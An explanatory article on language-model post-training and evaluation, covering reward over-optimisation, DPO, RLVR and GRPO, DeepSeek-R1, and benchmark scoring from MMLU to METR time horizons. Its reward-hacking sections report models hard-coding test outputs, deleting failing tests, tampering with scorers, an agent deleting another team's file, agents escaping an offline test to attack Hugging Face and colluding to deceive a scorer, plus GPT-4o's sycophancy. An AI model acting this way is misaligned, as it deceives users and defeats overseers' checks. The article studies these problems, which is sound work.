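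Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

The drift penalty stopped the model at an earlier point on the curve, much as ending the training sooner would have done, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings. Their experiment also treats the large reward model as the truth, so it leaves out any mistakes that such a model makes about real people.

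Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for answer length, a common bias in preference data, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends the theory by treating the amount of preference data and the permitted drift as separate budgets.

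### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a version that was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

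OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This is the company's own early diagnosis, and it published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

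The checks before launch did not stop the update. Scores on OpenAI's test sets looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. The trial was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

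Sycophancy can also grow without any ratings from users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 wrongly agreed with users across its training stages. This rate more than doubled after DPO and remained high through later training on checkable answers. In half of the DPO data, most pairs had a better answer from a large model and a worse one from a small model of the same family. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs judged by a GPT model.

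### Preference training in 2026

Developers' recent documents describe human comparisons as one of several sources of reward, often an indirect one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that post-training aims to produce an assistant that behaves according to the values in a written constitution. Crowd workers still contribute "preference selection", along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Neither document gives the amount of human data or its weight in the reward.

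Reports on open models give more detail. The Rufus-Air team collected no new human labels and took its rewards from a publicly available reward model, with a penalty for long answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using programs to check logic and code, other models to verify answers in science and mathematics, and a reward model for tasks that have no checkable answer. This reward model is a language model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Its developers trained it on selected preference pairs, with much the same loss as a classic reward model.

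*DeepSeek-V4* drops reward models that output a single number. For tasks without a checkable answer, the language model itself judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and to write at the same time. The paper reports that this method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust. However, because the same weights do both jobs, the model may overlook errors when judging that it also makes when writing.

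DeepSeek uses these rewards to train specialist models. The final model then learns by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities that the specialists give them. Meta's Muse Glimmer also learns this way, from a larger model. Its developers found this better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of its size. They also add rewards for particular behaviours, for example by penalising the model for sharing private information that a task does not require.

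OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, and does not mention human preference data. The description of training is only two paragraphs long, so this omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using such data. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it considers when setting rewards.

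## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Correctness is the easiest reward to automate when a question has a definite answer. A program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests, without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. The training algorithm then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

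### The group-relative calculation

The best-known algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO usually needs a second network of about the language model's size to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the other attempts at the same question. Each answer gets an advantage:

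advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Right answers out of eight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
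|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each right answer | none | +2.65 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | 0 | −0.38 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −2.65 | none |

The algorithm then changes the weights to increase the average, over the group, of

advantage × ln p(answer)

Practical versions also limit how much one update can change a token's probability, and many add a drift penalty like the one in preference training.

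If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The total push on the weights is greatest when half the answers are right, so developers want questions that the model sometimes gets right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training on problems of different difficulty, using the same number of generated answers for each difficulty level. Training on medium-difficulty problems gave the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks in all three model settings.

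Next-token loss is computed on existing text, and every token is a separate target, so a thousand tokens of a textbook provide a thousand corrections. In RLVR the model writes the text itself, and a solution of the same length gets a single reward, which gives every token the same advantage. Pointless steps in a correct solution therefore become more probable along with the good ones, and sound steps in a wrong solution become less probable. Because the reward depends on the result and not the wording, the model can learn to reach the answer by a method that nobody has written down. But RLVR can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally, whereas next-token training on a textbook can teach it a proof it would never have produced.

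### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested how much a model could learn from this kind of reward alone. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The model was prompted to write its reasoning first and then its answer, in separately marked parts. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for keeping to this format, and neither half depended on the content of the reasoning. A program checked mathematics answers against the key and ran submitted code on test cases.

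On AIME 2024, a hard competition for American school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Answers grew longer throughout training. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose abruptly. The researchers had not rewarded length or self-checking, so both presumably increased because longer, self-checked answers were right more often. However, the researchers did double the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and both accuracy and length then jumped.

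R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team started again from the same base model. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on a broader set that included writing, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined checkable rewards with reward models.

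| Score | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | First reinforcement learning | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

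R1-Zero scored almost as high as the final model on AIME and higher in graduate science, but it was poor at following instructions, and a judge rarely preferred its answers. Checkable rewards improved roughly the skills that the program could check. In the other stages, a reward for staying in one language slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because people find such answers easier to read. They used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because they had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

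R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no demonstrations, but its base model had already been pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had therefore seen many worked chains of reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

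### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning mainly picks out good answers, it may add no ability that the base model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

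pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model might solve one problem in 30% of its tries and another in 1%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy on a single try (pass@1) rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model is nearly certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

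Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

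Lucky guesses do not explain the result, although many tries make them more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of the 6 clear cases on AIME. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing.

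Their evidence is weaker for the claim that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They base this on the low perplexity the base model gave that reasoning, but they checked only two problems, with 16 answers each. The claim is also imprecise, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. In principle the base model can write any solution, so the practical question is how many tries it would take.

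By contrast, a model with 7 billion weights distilled from R1's written reasoning beat its base model however many tries each was allowed. This fits the difference between the objectives of distillation and reinforcement learning, since distillation supplies text that the smaller model would rarely or never have written.

NVIDIA researchers replied within weeks with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that performance kept improving on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. The gains were largest where the starting model was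 weak. Base models have already been trained heavily on mathematics, the subject of most of Yue and colleagues' tests.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but as training continued, the model stopped solving others, which offset more and more of this gain. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide new successes. Luck could account for some of them, because a problem with a 0.1% chance of being solved per try has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries and may be solved in the next 256. A second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, restricted updates to the problems with no success in eight tries, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

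Problems for which every sampled answer is wrong remain the bottleneck, since they provide no advantages to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of the training problems can overcome this, because a model that has mastered easier problems will sometimes solve a harder one, and one correct answer is enough to produce a signal.

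Studies of the networks' internal workings differ on how much reinforcement learning changes them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that most of the features linked to reasoning already existed in the base model and grew stronger, while only 13 started near zero and emerged during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which answers the model outputs but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely as they were. Neither result supports the idea that reinforcement learning rebuilds a model's reasoning from scratch, though arithmetic is a narrow test.

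The strong claim that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its base can no longer be defended, but most of the measured improvement still seems to come from more reliable success on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. How much new ability RLVR adds depends on the base model, the task and the length of training, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also concludes.

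The distinction matters less to users than the argument suggests. Someone who asks a question once gets one answer, and a solution that turns up once in 200 tries is useful only if something can pick it out. Reliability also compounds over the steps of a task. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. A model can therefore become able to do long tasks without learning any new kind of step.

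### Returns to more computing power

For pretraining, power laws describe how the loss falls with more compute. For reinforcement learning, the most systematic attempt at such a law is ScaleRL, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published in October 2025 after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on held-out problems:

accuracy = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

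C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that yields half the possible gain, and B is the steepness. If accuracy starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B = 1, it reaches 40% at C_mid, 50% at three times C_mid and 56% at nine times C_mid. Tripling the compute again adds less than three percentage points.

The researchers predicted the rest of a run from its early part, and the prediction held for a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that some design choices raise the ceiling on performance, while others mostly change how fast the model approaches it, so a method that leads in a short trial can fall behind in a long one. The curve and its ceiling depend on the model, method and set of problems, so the formula does not put a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

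Developers have published few figures for how much of their compute goes into this stage. DeepSeek reported about 101,000 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero, under 4% of the roughly 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3. At the end of 2025, it reported a post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. These three figures are measured differently. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers token by token, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so its share of GPU-hours can be larger than its share of arithmetic operations.

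Progress on benchmarks sped up as companies turned to this kind of training. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one capability score per model. It found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. It estimates that the change came in April 2024 and says only that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, five months later, in September. The timing makes reinforcement learning a plausible cause of the acceleration, but developers also changed their data, their base models and how much computing power models use when answering.

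### Rewards during pretraining

Exam questions with answer keys are scarce compared with ordinary text. Two proposals from 2025 create checkable questions from ordinary text by asking the model to reason before it predicts what comes next.

In Reinforcement Pre-Training, from Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, a model reads a passage, writes some reasoning and then names the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on competition mathematics problems and their solutions, concentrating on tokens that are hard to predict. The trained model then predicted the next token about as accurately as a model of the same family with 32 billion weights. The starting model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment did not replace ordinary pretraining.

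In the earlier example of "tea" (75%) and "coffee" (25%), next-token loss is lowest when the model matches those frequencies. But this all-or-nothing reward is highest when the model always says "tea", which gives an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.625 for matching the frequencies.

RLP, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a few months later, keeps the probabilities. The reward is the improvement that the reasoning brings:

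reward = ln p(next token | text and reasoning) − ln p₀(next token | text)

Here p₀ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward is 1.10. If the probability falls to 0.05, the reward is −0.69. The reward equals the reduction in next-token loss, so training can use any text, without an answer key. On a 12-billion-weight NVIDIA model, RLP raised the average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 42.8% to 61.3%. In a test with a smaller model, the RLP version kept its advantage after it and the comparison models received identical post-training. This suggests that RLP did more than teach early what post-training would have taught anyway.

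The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to using either method on a whole corpus. Ordinary pretraining scores every token of a long passage in one pass. If a model instead writes eight chains of 500 tokens for each prediction, it generates 4,000 tokens to learn from one. This is infeasible on a corpus of trillions of tokens, so both methods are better suited to a later stage of training on selected text than to pretraining from random weights.

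### How a flawed checker teaches cheating

A program that marks answers measures something narrower than what its developers want. Suppose a coding task comes with three tests, and the model makes eight attempts. Seven attempt a general solution but have a small bug, and all seven fail. The eighth just lists the three expected outputs, and it passes. Its advantage is +2.65, and the others get −0.38 each. The update makes listing the outputs more probable and makes the nearly correct programs less probable. If training goes on until all eight attempts list the outputs, every advantage is zero, and nothing in this reward pushes the model to stop.

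Researchers call this reward hacking, which the US standards agency NIST describes as a model converging on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. *ImpossibleBench* gives the example of an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug. Over-optimising against a learned reward model is the same problem. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks for this reason, and they list the lack of reliable rewards for tasks such as writing as a limitation of their method. A rule-based checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but it can still have gaps, as the coding example shows.

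Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models tool-use tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, reading the answer from nearby data or tampering with the function that computes the score. Closing off such shortcuts with simple changes to the task environments lowered the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7% (from about 6.5% to 0.8%), without lowering the rate of success. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when an honest solution is within reach. In 72% of the cases of cheating, the model's written reasoning contained an explicit justification, which a monitor that reads the reasoning could detect.

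Models that learn to cheat on training tasks can go on to more serious misbehaviour elsewhere, according to Anthropic research from August 2026 cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

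### Measured cheating rates in December 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched at the start of December 2026, compares 20 models on how often they cheat at ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Some of the results, including several that Faisal reports, are:

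| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

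With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. A score of 4.1% could therefore reflect a specific weakness in one scenario or a slight tendency to cheat in many. Faisal gives the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models a few points apart is much less certain.

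Detecting cheating is another source of error. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that studies usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to review agents' reasoning and actions, and presents the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

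Even an exact rate would not show which part of training caused it. The models in the tracker differ in their base models, training tasks and checkers, and in how their developers penalise cheating. A low rate could come from sound checkers during reinforcement learning, or from later training that suppresses cheating learned from faulty checkers. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, but many things can change between generations, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference.

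Cheating rates can also change greatly without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer's rejection, 34% still did. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, and only the material shown to the agents changed. To trace cheating to a flawed checker, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, one with the flawed checker and one with the flaw fixed, and give both the same test.

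## Scoring a finished model on benchmarks

Vaid's agents had the same weights but cheated at very different rates depending on what they could see. Ordinary benchmark scores likewise depend on the test setup, along with the model, the questions and the marking rule, and changing any of these can move a score by many percentage points.

### Four ways of marking

The scoring method that takes the least compute doesn't require the model to write an answer. On a multiple-choice test, a program counts the model's most probable option as its answer. This works even on base models, which may not follow instructions, but the program needs a rule for comparing options of different lengths. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. If the program compares total probabilities, it picks the first option, because the second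 has a probability of only 0.0625. It picks the second if it compares the average loss per token, which is 0.69 for that option and 1.61 for the first.

Such conventions can change how models rank. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), Hugging Face compared three programs for running the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The first compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. The second required the correct letter to be the most probable of all tokens. The third, which Hugging Face's leaderboard used at the time, compared the probabilities of the full answers.

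| MMLU score | Letters A to D | Most probable token | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

LLaMA led by seven or eight points when scored with the first two programs and trailed by four with the third, although the weights and questions were the same.

A second method is to let the model write an answer and then grade it. A program that compares a final number with an answer key may mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. A language model often grades longer answers, but it may favour long or confident writing.

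For code, a third method is to run it against tests that the model should not have seen. Code can pass these tests and still not be good enough for a colleague to accept. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic scoring.

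For agents, the evaluator has to supply an environment. A program called a scaffold, or harness, gives the model tools, runs its commands on a computer and returns the output. This continues until the model submits its work or runs out of tokens or time. METR's staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about a thousand runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people review the flagged runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

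In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

### Attempts, tools and setup

If a model succeeds in 70% of independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. A developer could report any of these numbers as the model's performance. The 34% figure is most relevant to someone who needs the same job done reliably every day.

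In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%. If attempts were independent, three tries would raise the chance of at least one success to 87.5%, but here they would raise it only to about 63%, because extra tries don't help on tasks the agent always fails.

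Tools and setup can matter as much as the number of tries. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result. In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's figures as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup.

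A company that builds a product on Astra will also fit its software to the model, so the 100% score from the adapted setup may better indicate what the company can achieve. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would be misleading, because some of the gap comes from the adapted setup, and Fable might also score higher with a setup of its own.

### The life of MMLU

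MMLU went from extremely hard for language models to nearly useless for measuring their progress in about five years. It has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores rose by more than 42 points from 2020 to 2023, but by less than four over the next two years.

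*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates, from a manual recheck, that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty. More than half of the virology questions checked had errors. A model that knew every subject perfectly would get the other 93.5% right, but it would gain a point on a faulty question only when its answer happened to match the key. If that happened a quarter of the time, it would score about 95%. A score well above that would suggest that the model had memorised the answer key, including its mistakes, which is a form of contamination.

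Lee writes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that differences within this range could be random noise. For a share p of right answers on n questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On a test with 14,000 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 0.25 points, which is too small to explain a gap of several points. The prompts, marking conventions and faulty questions are more likely causes, and none of them is much evidence of which model knows more. Noise is a larger problem for short tests. GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test in the DeepSeek-R1 results, has 198 questions. At a score of 80%, the standard error is nearly three points, so two models five points apart may be equally good.

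Companies have mostly stopped reporting MMLU in favor of harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators include MMLU's lead author. According to Lee, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Switching to harder tests makes it possible to tell models apart again, but it interrupts the historical record, because a score of 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam has no obvious equivalent on MMLU.

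### Joining tests into one index

A capability index repairs the record by estimating how hard each test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch AI's capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows from item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare people who sat different exams. Its basic formula is

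predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The predicted score is 50% when C equals D. When C is far below D, the model scores close to zero or at the level of guessing, and when C is far above D, the model has saturated the test.

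Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, a new one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1.

| | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model Z | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Models X and Z have no test in common, but Y was scored on both models' tests, so the formula can place Z five units above X. In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the known scores. Ho and colleagues combined results from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way, without running new tests.

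Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention, as is the size of the unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on Epoch's scale and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5 is 20 units ahead, but calling it 15% more capable would be meaningless because that percentage depends on the choice of zero point.

Ho and colleagues accept that a single number over-simplifies. A model that is excellent at code and mediocre at law can get the same score as one with the opposite profile. The index also has the same faults as its benchmarks, including that developers tend to optimise for them.

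### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's measure, which it introduced in March 2025, has a unit that people can understand without a table of benchmarks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. With t for the time that a task takes a skilled person, h for the model's horizon and p for its chance of success, METR's formula can be written as

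ln[p / (1 − p)] = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the index, with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty. The slope β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 27% of four-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is 46 minutes for this model.

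The human times come mostly from paid professionals averaging about five years of relevant experience. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the set of 228 tasks that METR used until the autumn of 2026. About four people typically attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.

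A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, which agents usually finish much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained with a clear criterion for success, so the result does not mean that a model can do any two hours of office work. METR compares the people being timed to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, because an employee who already knew the code would often be quicker.

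Lee puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but by then the estimates had become very uncertain. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

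Saturation makes the scores of strong models bunch together below a ceiling on MMLU, but on METR's scale it widens the error bars, because a model that solves most of the hardest tasks provides little evidence of where it would start to fail. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. From May 2026, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

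Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but measuring how long people take to complete them is expensive. At $50 an hour, the minimum METR pays, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, as Lee calculates, and four would cost $32,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the month that an attempt takes.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results on November 20, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarises reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold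 in a year.

Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two kinds of task, and the result on the first depends on the taste of one organisation's staff. But one would expect this weakness, because reinforcement learning has relied most on answers that a program can check.

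In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capability index.

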